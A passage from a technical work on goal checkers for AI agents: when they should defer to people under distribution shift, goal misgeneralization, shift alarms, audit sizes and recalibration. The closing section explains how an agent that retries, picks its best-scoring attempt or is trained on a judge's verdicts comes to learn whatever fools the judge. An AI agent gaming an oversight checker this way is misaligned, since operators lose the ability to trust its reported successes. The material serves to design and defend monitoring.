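The consistent selective strategy can defer far too much even when new outcomes don't differ from the calibration cases. If the user has rejected all 1,000 labelled summaries, the acceptable interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and around the labelled lengths, so the strategy defers on every new length.

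Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by looking at the new outcomes before choosing where to defer. Suppose the checker has 1,000 unlabelled new summaries. It defers only in gaps that contain more than ten of them, and rejects everywhere else. The acceptable interval lies inside a single gap, so the checker makes at most ten errors. If the new summaries come from the same source as the old ones, a given gap has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing more than ten, and the checker will usually defer in one gap or none.

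Without the unlabelled cases, no rule could do this. Nearly every checker makes some mistake, and the new outcomes may consist almost entirely of repetitions of it. In an experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a few that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to defer, deferred 24% of the time on this set and 21% on ordinary letters, but its published error rate rose from 0.02% to 77%. (The 77% can't include the ordinary half of the test set, on which the network was almost always right.)

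The formal framework is called PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled cases from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of outcomes on which it will give h's verdict. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy

Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x ∈ S] ≤ ε

for all distributions P and Q and any true rule f on the list of readings. The first term is the deferral rate on old cases and the second is generalized risk on new ones. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the two terms separate limits, which suits an operator who minds errors much more than questions.

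The guarantee limits deferral on old cases, although the operator will use the checker only on new ones. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a low deferral rate on new cases is impossible in general, because they may have nothing in common with the old ones. If the new distribution Q is the same as the old distribution P, the limit applies to new cases too, and it weakens as Q differs more from P.

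The operator can convert the limit on generalized risk into a limit on selective risk by dividing it by coverage on the new cases. The operator can measure this coverage without labels.

### How Rejectron chooses where to defer

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when some reading fits every label:

1. Choose a reading h that fits all the old labels.
2. Among the other readings that fit them, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new cases not yet deferred.
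3. If it disagrees on at most a share ε of all the new cases, stop.
4. Otherwise, defer wherever that reading disagrees with h, and return to step 2.

In the summary example, suppose h accepts lengths up to 5.5 pages. The reading with a 5-page limit differs from h on half the new summaries, so Rejectron defers on those. The reading with a 6-page limit differs on the other half, so after two rounds the checker defers on everything between 5 and 6 pages. But if only 0.5% of new summaries were in that range and ε were 1%, Rejectron would stop immediately and decide all the new summaries.

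The error guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the readings available in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new cases, the search would find a reading that disagrees with h at least that much, and Rejectron would continue. Each round defers more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Rejectron never defers on a labelled old case, because all the readings it uses agree there. It uses few readings, which keeps the deferral region simple enough that further cases from the same source as the old ones seldom fall in it. If the class of possible readings has VC dimension d, the deferral rate on these further cases is at most about d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors. A smaller ε means fewer errors on new cases but more deferrals on old ones, and the two rates balance when ε is about √(d/n).

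The exact bound limits deferral on old cases to ε* and generalized risk on new cases to 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For intervals, d = 2. With 10,000 labelled cases, 10,000 unlabelled ones and δ = 0.05, the limits are 13% for deferral and 26% for errors. Reducing the error limit to 1% takes about 11 million cases of each kind. The bound covers the worst possible shift, so Rejectron may do much better on a mild one.

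When P and Q are the same, a learner that never defers has an error rate of order d/n, which is much smaller than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable in PQ learning, and a small version of their construction shows why. Suppose old outcomes come in 6,400 equally common types and people have labelled 800 outcomes. New outcomes come from only 80 of those types, and the user rejects exactly one of the 80. People will have labelled about nine of the 80 types. If the checker defers on the other 71 or so, it defers on 1.1% of old cases. If it accepts them, it is probably wrong about one type, which makes up 1.25% of new cases but only 0.016% of old ones.

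Collecting more unlabelled cases can't make up for having too few labelled ones, or vice versa, because a related lower bound depends on the smaller of the two numbers.

An operator who asks a language model for competing readings, as described earlier, could approximate step 2 by asking for the reading that reverses as many of this week's verdicts as possible. The proof doesn't cover this approximation either.

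### How much more the checker will defer

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The outcomes on which the checker defers are one such set, so their probability under Q exceeds their probability under P by at most this distance:

deferral on new cases ≤ deferral on old cases + TV(P, Q)

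If the checker defers on 5% of old cases and the distance is 0.4, it defers on at most 45% of new ones, so coverage is at least 55%. If the distributions don't overlap, the upper limit on deferrals is at least 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The summary example is close to this extreme, since almost no old summaries were between 5 and 6 pages long and all the new ones are.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier of edible mushrooms trained on 100 equally common species. The new cases come from ten equally common species, nine of them familiar. The distance is 0.91, mainly because 91 of the old species are absent from the new cases, but a checker that never defers on a familiar species will defer on only 10% of new cases.

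### When new cases are at most w times as likely

Another way to measure a shift is the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common outcome x is in new cases as in old ones. If the ratio never exceeds w, any event is at most w times as probable in new cases as in old ones.

Suppose tasks that delete files grow from 1% of all tasks to 20%, so that w = 20. If the checker decided 1% of old cases wrongly and all of those were deletions, it will decide 20% of new cases wrongly. To keep generalized risk below 1% after such a shift, the risk must be below 0.05% beforehand. Certifying that takes 5,990 cases without a wrong verdict, 20 times as many as for 1%.

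Selective risk can grow even more. Suppose a checker defers on 10% of old cases and wrongly decides another 1%. At w = 20, it could wrongly decide 20% of new cases and defer on the other 80%, so every verdict it gives would be wrong.

Density ratios also limit deferral. If some outcomes are at most w times as common as before, the checker defers on them at most w times as often, as a share of all cases. In the mushroom example, the familiar species are ten times as common as before, but the checker never deferred on them, so the limit is correctly zero. In the deletion example, if the checker used to defer on 5% of cases, the limit is 20 × 5% = 100%, which is useless. The total variation distance is only 0.19, so the earlier bound limits deferral to 5% + 19% = 24%.

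If the operator knew P and Q, the agent could defer wherever the density ratio exceeds 1/ε. It would then defer on less than a fraction ε of old cases, and its generalized risk on new cases would be at most 1/ε times its error rate on old cases. With ε = 5% and an error rate of 0.05% on old cases, the generalized risk would be at most 1%.

### Weighted conformal methods

Weighted conformal methods use density ratios to correct the calibration itself. Ordinary conformal methods treat every calibration case as equally representative of the next case. The weighted version gives each case the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), so a case that is 20 times as common in new work counts 20 times as much. The standard rule of conformal risk control, (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, becomes

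(total weight of errors + w_new) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w_new) ≤ α

where w_new is the weight of the new case. The checker uses the lowest threshold that satisfies this inequality, and defers if none does. As before, the guarantee limits the average generalized risk.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, 10 of them deletions with weight 20 and the other 989 with weight 0.81. The total weight is about 999. For a new deletion, the left-hand side is 20/1,019, or 2.0%, even if the checker made no errors. A 1% limit therefore forces the checker to defer on every deletion, which is a fifth of the new work. The checker would need about 1,980 calibration cases without an error before it could decide a deletion. For other tasks, the rule allows 11 errors on non-deletion calibration cases but none on deletions.

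This is sensible behaviour, but it depends on correct weights. If the operator believes that deletions are only five times as common when they are really 20 times as common, the checker will decide on too many deletions instead of abstaining. The method also fails for any kind of outcome that did not occur in the calibration cases, because no finite weight can represent it. The summaries between 5 and 6 pages come close to this. Like the other results, this one assumes that the user's goal is unchanged.

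A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, the case's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that learning these weights is impossible in general. Suppose there are a million equally likely outcomes. A few hundred old cases and a few hundred new ones will probably have none in common, whether the two sources draw from the same outcomes or share none.

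For agents, the practical compromise is to group tasks by kind and weight the calibration cases by how common each kind is in deployment relative to calibration. These weights require only counts, but they are right only if the mix of outcomes within each kind has stayed the same.

### Charging for each deferral

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses Chow's setting, where an error has a loss of 1 and a deferral a loss of α. Its method takes labelled old cases and a batch of unlabelled new ones. It considers every reading that fits the labels and chooses where to defer so that the largest loss, if any one of those readings were true, is as small as possible. The calculation uses only known quantities, so it doesn't require estimating a density ratio.

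The average loss is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

The first term is the loss from deferring where the distributions don't overlap. The method can choose to defer on exactly those cases, so it does about as well as someone who knew both distributions. With the usual losses of 20 for an error and 1 for a question, α is 0.05. If the distance between the distributions is 0.4, with d = 2 and n = 10,000, the bound on the loss for 1,000 new cases is 400 + 119 = 519. Sending all of them to people would give a loss of 1,000.

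If one new summary falls in each of the 1,001 gaps, the consistent selective strategy defers on them all, for a loss of 1,001. Kalai and Kanade's method can reject them all, for a loss of 20, because at most one verdict can be wrong.

The sampling term shrinks as d/n, not √(d/n), because the method puts no limit on deferrals among old cases. For any k of at least 1, the bound can replace total variation distance with the amount by which Q exceeds k times P, if the sampling term is multiplied by k. For the mushrooms, k = 10 reduces the distance term from 0.91α to 0.1α. Kalai and Kanade also prove that an attacker who changes a share γ of the new cases can add at most αγ to the loss.

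This method is less useful to an operator with a strict error limit, because a bound of 519 on the loss still allows nearly 26 errors per 1,000 cases with no deferrals. The method also requires the losses to be specified in advance. Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, remove that requirement by training one predictor that the operator can later adapt to new losses, including different losses for false acceptances and false rejections. Their results assume that the distribution of cases stays the same.

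### Refusing a batch, resisting attacks and stopping mid-task

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) allows the learner to refuse a whole batch of new cases. The learner examines the unlabelled batch and must accept it if the distribution hasn't changed. Whenever it accepts, its classifier must be accurate on the new cases. An operator using this approach would send a whole week's outcomes to human reviewers if the week looked unusual.

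Refusing whole batches can make the computation easier, and the paper gives efficient algorithms for several classes of rules. But some classes that are easy to learn without a shift have no efficient algorithm of this type. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that recent work has shown this model and PQ learning to be equivalent without assumptions about the distributions.

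*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a learner that judges cases one at a time. Ordinary cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can insert any others among them. The same true rule determines the labels of both kinds, and the learner doesn't know which cases are ordinary. Every wrong verdict counts against the learner, but a deferral counts only if the case was ordinary. This seems a fair way to score a checker when attackers plant misleading outcomes, since a person should see those anyway.

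If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, Blanchard and colleagues' method makes at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and, on average, at most two wrongful deferrals. For d = 2 and T = 10,000, that is at most 64 mistakes, however many cases the attacker inserts.

An unknown distribution makes the problem much harder. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves that for any α between 0 and 1, an attacker can force either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) wrongful deferrals over T rounds, even when d = 1. Blanchard and colleagues match this rate, with a factor of d on the deferrals, if the attacker chooses the inserted cases in advance. Over 10,000 rounds, reducing mistakes from the order of 100 to 10 therefore raises wrongful deferrals from the order of 100 to 1,000. If the attacker can react to the learner's answers, comparable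 guarantees exist only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

These online results assume that the learner sees the true label either in every round or only after it gives a verdict, but a goal checker usually sees the label only when it defers.

An agent may also need to stop before it finishes a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this problem. The learner has an expert's demonstrations from the old environment and recordings from the new one that show the situations the expert met but not the actions the expert took. For a computer agent, the recordings could be screen recordings without the clicks.

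The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses several policies that fit the demonstrations, one to control the agent and a few others to act as validators. The agent continues while every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. A few validators are enough because of an argument similar to exchangeability. If the expert's policy and K validators were all drawn at random from the same pool, the expert would be the first to disagree with the agent with probability at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. A game-theoretic argument extends this to an expert who isn't a random draw.

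For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations needed grows as ln |Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. It doesn't grow with the length of the task if the total cost of a run stays bounded. The guarantee limits how often the agent stops in the old environment and how costly its actions are before it stops in the new one. As with Rejectron, the agent may stop almost immediately in a very different environment.

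### When no reading is exactly right

These guarantees mostly assume that one of the readings is exactly right. Without a shift, a list whose best reading errs on a share η of cases is almost as good, because a learner with enough labels can get close to that error rate without deferring. An arbitrary shift makes a small error in the best reading much more serious.

Suppose ten types of outcome each make up 1% of old cases, and people labelled all of them "satisfied". New outcomes are spread evenly over these ten types, and the user rejects one type, perhaps because they changed their mind or because the old labels for it were wrong. A reading of the instructions that rejects only this type disagrees with the labels on just 1% of old cases and is right on every new one, but the checker can't identify the type. If it accepts all ten types, it is wrong on 10% of new cases. If it defers on all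 ten, it defers on 10% of old cases and on every new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this construction to prove a general lower bound. If all the learner knows is that some reading errs on at most a share η of old cases and η′ of new ones, it can't guarantee that deferral on old cases plus generalized risk on new ones is below

max{√(η/8), η′}

At η = 1%, the first term is 3.5%. For a combined guarantee of 1%, at least one reading in the list must match the labels on at least 99.92% of old cases. Few lists of readings for a vague instruction will meet that standard, especially when the labels come from the benchmark scripts described earlier.

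Rejectron can still run if the operator knows η and allows readings that contradict a few old labels, but the guarantees are weak. At η = η′ = 1%, even with unlimited data, they only limit errors on new cases to 30% and deferrals on old cases to 57%.

Random labelling errors are less harmful than systematic ones. If each label has less than a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, more old cases can correct the mistakes, although the number required grows as n².

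Goel and colleagues give the closest result to a guarantee for a changed goal, allowing the experts in the old and new environments to follow different policies. Let Δ be the smallest value for which a single policy departs from the old expert in at most a fraction Δ of old runs and from the new expert in at most a fraction Δ of new runs. The rate of stopping in the old environment and the agent's excess cost in the new one are both of order √Δ, plus terms that shrink with more data.

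If the new wishes concern only situations that never came up before, one policy can satisfy both experts and Δ is zero. But if the user has reversed an old preference, every policy contradicts one of the experts. Suppose 15% of both old and new summaries are between 4 and 5 pages long, and the user used to accept them but now rejects them. Any policy is wrong on at least 7.5% of either the old cases or the new ones, so √Δ is at least 27%. Asking the user again is far more effective. A random sample of 19 new summaries has a 95% chance of including at least one in the affected range, and the user's answer would reveal the change.

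## Measuring the failure under shift, and recalibrating

The bounds in the previous section allow for the worst possible shift. Experiments with more ordinary shifts show that a system can lose most of its reliability on some kinds of cases while the averages operators usually watch barely change.

### An average of 86% and a class at zero

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which pick the class name that best fits a picture without training on that list of classes. They set a conformal threshold on ImageNet photographs so that the set of candidate classes would contain the right class 90% of the time. They then used the same threshold on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each of the same 1,000 classes.

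Average conformal coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three families. But coverage for the worst class was zero, so the prediction set never contained the right answer. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. If the true rate were 90% for every class, almost none would fall that low by chance.

Each class makes up only a thousandth of the drawings, so a class whose coverage falls from 90% to zero lowers the average by less than 0.1 percentage points. Easy pictures also keep the average up. When a model's first guess was right, the set contained the right class 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% when the first guess was wrong. CLIP's first guess was right on 48% of the drawings, which gives an average coverage of roughly 0.48 × 0.98 + 0.52 × 0.75 = 0.86. The worst classes consist mostly of pictures that the model's first guess gets wrong.

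These percentages are conformal coverage, not the share of cases decided. A system that acted only on single-class sets would have deferred 59% to 82% of the drawings, depending on the model. Under a looser rule allowing up to five classes, SigLIP kept 74% of the drawings at 90% conformal coverage. Its first guess was right on only 77% of those, so acting on it would have meant a selective risk of 23%.

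Sharma and Dutta also tried several repairs. The table shows their results for CLIP on the drawings.

| Repair | What it needs from the new data | Average conformal coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| A threshold for each class, set on photographs | Nothing | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Realigning the scores with a batch of drawings (Conf-OT) | Unlabelled drawings | 90% | 0% | 28 |
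| A threshold for each class, set on drawings | Labelled drawings | 91% | 75% | 39 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage but left the worst class at zero. The operator could not have identified the weak classes beforehand, because a class's accuracy on photographs had almost no correlation with its conformal coverage on drawings (0.14). Accuracy on the drawings correlated more strongly with coverage (0.70), but measuring it requires labels. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. The most accurate one classified 73% of the drawings correctly but still left 11% of classes below 70% coverage.

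Shift was only part of the cause. The worst class was already at about 20% on the original photographs, and CLIP had a class at 18% on an unshifted collection of car models. An operator should therefore check each kind of task separately before and after launch. This takes far fewer labels for goal judgments than for ImageNet. In the study, 15 labels per class meant 15,000 labels and raised the worst class only to about 53%. For ten kinds of task, 50 labels each would total 500.

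### Asking only after the mistake

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent crosses obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agents had learned to go right, which was consistent with getting the coin on every training level.

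Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help. At each step it could act by itself or take an action from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They compared three kinds of rule for when to ask:

- Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, measured for example by the probability of its likeliest action.
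- Two rules used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that measures how far an observation is from those seen in training. One version received the screen image and the other received the agent's internal features.
- A random rule asked with a fixed probability at every step.

All the rules did better than never asking, and the five uncertainty rules did about equally well. But when the rules asked equally often, the random rule clearly beat the uncertainty rules and roughly matched the anomaly detectors.

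Timing seems to be the reason. The uncertainty rules triggered requests for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin and the level had not ended. They rarely triggered one when the agent met a coin in the middle of a level. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor had more chances to steer the agent to the coin.

To see how good a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels. The rule that received the screen image had the agent ask on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the agent's internal features had it ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, having learned to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both rules did far better than the others, and better than the mentor playing alone.

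Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since a rule trained for reward may rely on ledges simply because they are easier to use. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test. Other results also support this conclusion. Langosco and colleagues found that having a coin in view did not significantly change the network's estimate of future reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on right-hand coins collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and greater skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference.

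If two situations x and x′ produce the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), any confidence score computed from those features is the same for both, so no threshold can make the agent ask in one and act in the other. A checker that reads a text summary of an agent's work has this problem if the summary omits file names. The corrected report then looks the same to the checker whether the agent replaced the original or saved a copy, so its confidence is the same in both cases.

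The checker needs the file name in its input, but it may still ignore it, as the game-playing agent ignored a coin that was always on the screen. The operator should therefore also change only the file name in some test cases and see whether the verdict or the score changes. For language-model checkers, missing evidence is probably a more common problem than ignored evidence, because their training covers far more than one game's rewards.

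Agents can also learn the distinction in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that favour situations where the intended goal and its substitute differ.

A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask in 19 game and robot environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more elaborate rules in several. Among rules trained with access to the test environments, those whose inputs included the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that used only the agent's internal information.

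Danesh and colleagues also found a way to choose a threshold without seeing the test conditions. They train a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks and use the fully trained agent as its mentor, which imitates the gap between an agent and its mentor after a shift. Rules chosen this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. A similar test for a goal checker could leave one kind of task out of development, then measure whether the confidence score drops on those tasks.

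### Ranking cases better under shift

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, define selective risk and coverage over all the cases a classifier will encounter, including inputs that look unfamiliar and cases whose true label is not among the classifier's options. A goal checker encounters the second kind when a task is broken, such as a request for the battery percentage of a machine without a battery.

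Liang and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar cases is not enough, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about a familiar one. One score they propose is the margin between the network's two largest raw outputs. But when only two verdicts are possible, the verdict's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), so the margin and the probability rank cases identically and a goal checker gains nothing by switching from one to the other.

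Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, build on this work with a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x)/p_w(x)

Here p_c is the distribution of cases the classifier gets right, and p_w is the distribution of cases it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, no rule that defers the same share of right verdicts lets fewer wrong ones through than a threshold on p_c/p_w. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is a constant times the odds that the verdict is right. The ideal ranking is therefore the same as Franc and colleagues' ranking by conditional risk, and Heng and Soh's contribution is their method of estimating it.

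One of their estimates splits labelled cases into right and wrong verdicts and measures a new case's distance to its nearest neighbours in each group. If the typical distance is 2 to the right verdicts and 6 to the wrong ones, the score is ln(6/2) ≈ 1.1. Another estimate fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group. Both work best when combined with the margin or the top probability. The table gives 100 times the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

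| Classifier and test data | Top probability | Margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, average over seven image sets | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| EVA, average over four image sets | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| DistilBERT, shifted product reviews | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

On images, most of the improvement over the top probability came from the margin, which can't help a checker that chooses between only two verdicts. On text, the best combination reduced the area by only about 2%.

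The method also needs many wrong verdicts. With about 1,000 labelled images, roughly one per class, the neighbour-based combination was no better than the margin alone on ordinary ImageNet (4.81 against 4.83). Heng and Soh recommend using 25 to 50 neighbours, but the checker in the running example made only 60 errors on 1,000 tasks, so the nearest wrong verdicts would be 40% to 80% of all its errors.

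The labelled cases also come from before the shift, so the ratio can mislead if outcomes start to go wrong in new ways. Even a better ranking does not restore a certificate, because the error rate above the old threshold may still have risen.

### An alarm on the deferral rate

Tracking the deferral rate requires no labels. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use it to test for shift. From a sample of unlabelled cases, they compute a lower bound on coverage at each of ten thresholds, using the same binomial method that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for errors. They then add up how far coverage in a window of new cases falls below each bound, and raise an alarm if the total is too large.

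They tested this on ImageNet with shifts such as noise, rotation and deliberately altered images. For the network ResNet-50, the probability that a shifted window scores higher than an unshifted one (the AUROC) was 78% for windows of 10 images, 95% for 50 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Subtle shifts required larger windows. When the images were zoomed out slightly, which lowered the network's accuracy by less than two points, it took a window of 500 images for the AUROC to reach 94%.

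Monitoring a single threshold worked poorly. In one example, coverage was normal at the 90% level but well below its bound at the 40% level, so the operator should also monitor stricter thresholds than the one in use.

The proof of the bounds mistakenly treats thresholds chosen from the data as if they were fixed beforehand, as Selection with Guaranteed Risk also does. The mistake matters little here because unlabelled cases are plentiful. With 50,000 of them, a standard inequality shows that, with 99% probability, the observed coverage is within 0.73 percentage points of the true coverage at every threshold simultaneously.

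Suppose the checker decided 80% of last month's 50,000 tasks, so its true coverage was at least 79.3%. If coverage is still that high, the chance that it decides 144 or fewer of the next 200 tasks is below 1%, so 144 is a reasonable alarm level. This alarm would catch a fall in coverage to 70% in about three out of four windows of 200 tasks, and a fall to 65% in nearly all of them.

Coverage can also rise if a classifier becomes overconfident. Bar-Shalom and colleagues provide a matching upper bound for this case, although they never saw it in their experiments. Tracking a goal checker's acceptances and rejections separately is also useful, because the deferral rate would stay at 20% if acceptances rose from 56% to 70% of tasks and rejections fell from 24% to 10%.

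Several kinds of shift leave the deferral rate unchanged or nearly so:

- The user's wishes change but the outcomes do not, as when a manager starts to want shorter summaries.
- The agent starts to fail in a way that the checker's evidence or features don't capture, such as saving a copy under a new name.
- Two changes cancel out, for example when both very easy and very hard tasks become more common.
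- The change affects only a rare kind of task. If deletions are 1% of tasks, they can move the overall deferral rate by at most one point.

Better analysis of unlabelled cases can't close this gap completely. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method using old labels and new unlabelled cases can guarantee calibrated probabilities without further assumptions. For any such method, two possible new conditions produce identical unlabelled data, and the method's average calibration error is 25 points or more in at least one of them. Somebody therefore has to ask the user, as after any change of goal.

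### How many acceptances to audit

The operator can catch these shifts by having people check a random sample of accepted outcomes. Labels from deferred cases can't replace this sample, because the checker was less confident about those cases than about the ones it accepted. As with the calibration set, the reviewers need to see the actual files and settings.

Suppose 1% of acceptances used to be false and the operator wants to notice a rise to 5%. At 5%, a sample of 59 acceptances has a 95% chance of containing at least one false one. But at the old rate of 1%, it still has a 45% chance, so an alarm that goes off at the first error would go off too often when the rate hasn't risen. A larger sample, with an alarm that requires more errors, distinguishes the two rates much better.

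| Acceptances audited | Alarm at this many false | Chance of an alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 132 | 4 | 4% | 90% |
| 181 | 5 | 4% | 95% |

Smaller increases take far more audits to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% as reliably as in the middle row takes about 1,200 audited acceptances.

The operator with 50,000 tasks a month has about 6,500 acceptances a week, so 132 audits a week cover 2% of them. If the false share jumped to 5%, more than 300 false acceptances could go through before the first weekly test. Auditing 132 a day and testing daily would reduce that to fewer than 50. But more frequent tests produce more false alarms. Even weekly tests with a 4% false-alarm rate have a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in 13 weeks, which is a reason to use the anytime-valid tests described in the next section.

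A random sample of all acceptances can also miss a failure confined to one kind of task. If deletions are 1% of acceptances and the checker starts getting them all wrong, the overall share of false acceptances rises only to about 2%, and the 132-case audit has a 27% chance of raising the alarm. Checking even three deletions would reveal the problem. It makes sense to reserve some audits for each kind of task whose mistakes are hard to undo, and to count them separately from the random sample.

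### When an alarm goes off

A change in the deferral rate shows that conditions are different, though not that errors have become more common. It is still enough to invalidate the certificate, which assumed unchanged conditions. The following procedure covers both alarms:

1. Stop relying on the certificate. Have people check acceptances before anyone acts on them, starting with those that would be hardest to undo. Don't simply raise the threshold, because the new errors may have high confidence scores.
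2. Find out what changed. Compare the mix of tasks, the agent's version, the software and the evidence available to the checker. Ask some users about recent outcomes, including ones that look routine.
3. Relabel old cases if the goal changed, and discard them if nobody can tell what the user would now say. If the checker lacks a fact, give it access to the fact before adjusting any score.
4. Draw a new random calibration set from tasks finished after the change. Leave out the audit sample that triggered the alarm, because it is unrepresentative: the alarm went off when the sample happened to contain many errors. Those cases are still useful for improving the checker.
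5. Run the fixed-sequence test again, and compute new coverage bounds for the deferral alarm.

A few labels can improve the probabilities before there are enough for a certificate. Afrin and Shihab compared two ways of rescaling a judge's scores for a new kind of task, using 13 language-model judges and eight kinds of task, such as arithmetic and summarization. A one-parameter rescaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task had a "harm rate" of 9%, apparently the share of transfers in which it made matters worse, compared with 34% for a rescaling fitted on another task. Each test used only 24 cases, so the individual results are noisy. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it is useful mainly for Chow's rule.

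If conditions keep alternating between easier and harder periods, calibrating on a harder one is safer, although this protects only average coverage and not coverage for the worst class. In Sharma and Dutta's experiments, thresholds set on drawings gave 93% conformal coverage on ordinary photographs, while thresholds set on photographs gave only 86% on drawings.

A new certificate requires as many labelled acceptances as the first, at least 299 for a 1% limit. If conditions are likely to change again before people can label that many, the operator has to accept a looser limit or leave those tasks to people.

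## Keeping a guarantee when the agent retries and chooses its outcomes

A new certificate can stop holding even if the tasks, the software and the user's wishes all stay the same, because an agent doesn't submit outcomes at random. It may retry after each rejection or submit the best of several attempts, and its developers may train it on the checker's verdicts. Each of these practices sends the checker more outcomes that it wrongly accepts.

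### Fifty attempts, a hundred judgments

Suppose an agent can't do a task, and a judge accepts 2% of failed attempts. If the judge's errors on different attempts are independent, it accepts at least one of 50 failed attempts with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. If the judge accepts every failure on one task in 50 and none on the others, retrying leaves the figure at 2%. It approaches 100% if each attempt tests a different weakness of the judge. An agent that changes its approach after every rejection is probably closer to the 100% end.

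Errors also accumulate over separate tasks. If errors are again independent, a checker with a 1% error rate has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of making at least one error in 100 judgments. If errors cluster, the expected number is still one, but both zero errors and many errors become more likely. To keep the chance of any error in 100 judgments below 5% without assuming independence, the operator needs an error rate of at most 0.05% per judgment. This is the same limit as in the earlier deletion example, where certifying it took 5,990 error-free cases.

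Retries weaken a guarantee most when some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. Suppose the agent always succeeds at 800 of 1,000 tasks and always fails at the other 200, while the judge accepts every success and 2% of failures. With one attempt per task, about 4 of 804 acceptances are false, or 0.5%. With up to 50 attempts per task, and if the judge's errors are independent, about 127 of 927 are false, or 14%. The judge already accepts all the successes on the first attempt, so retries add only false acceptances.

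### Why selection breaks exchangeability

An operator might set the threshold at the highest score among 99 failed attempts in the calibration set. One further failed attempt, exchangeable with those 99, has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher. But if the agent makes 50 such attempts and submits the one with the highest score, the chance of exceeding the threshold rises to 50/149, or 34%, because each of the 149 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The submitted attempt isn't exchangeable with the calibration cases, even though each of the 50 was, because the agent chose it for its score.

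Training on the judge's verdicts selects attempts in the same way, and the agent then learns from the selected attempts. On the 200 tasks that the agent can't do, every accepted attempt is a false acceptance, so an agent trained to imitate its accepted attempts learns whatever fooled the judge. The share of failed outcomes that the judge accepts can then rise from 2% towards 100%, even if the judge doesn't change. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem in their tank example. If the Soviets learn about the classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones, the new pictures depend on the classifier and its guarantees no longer hold. Spammers already disguise their messages in this way to get past spam filters.

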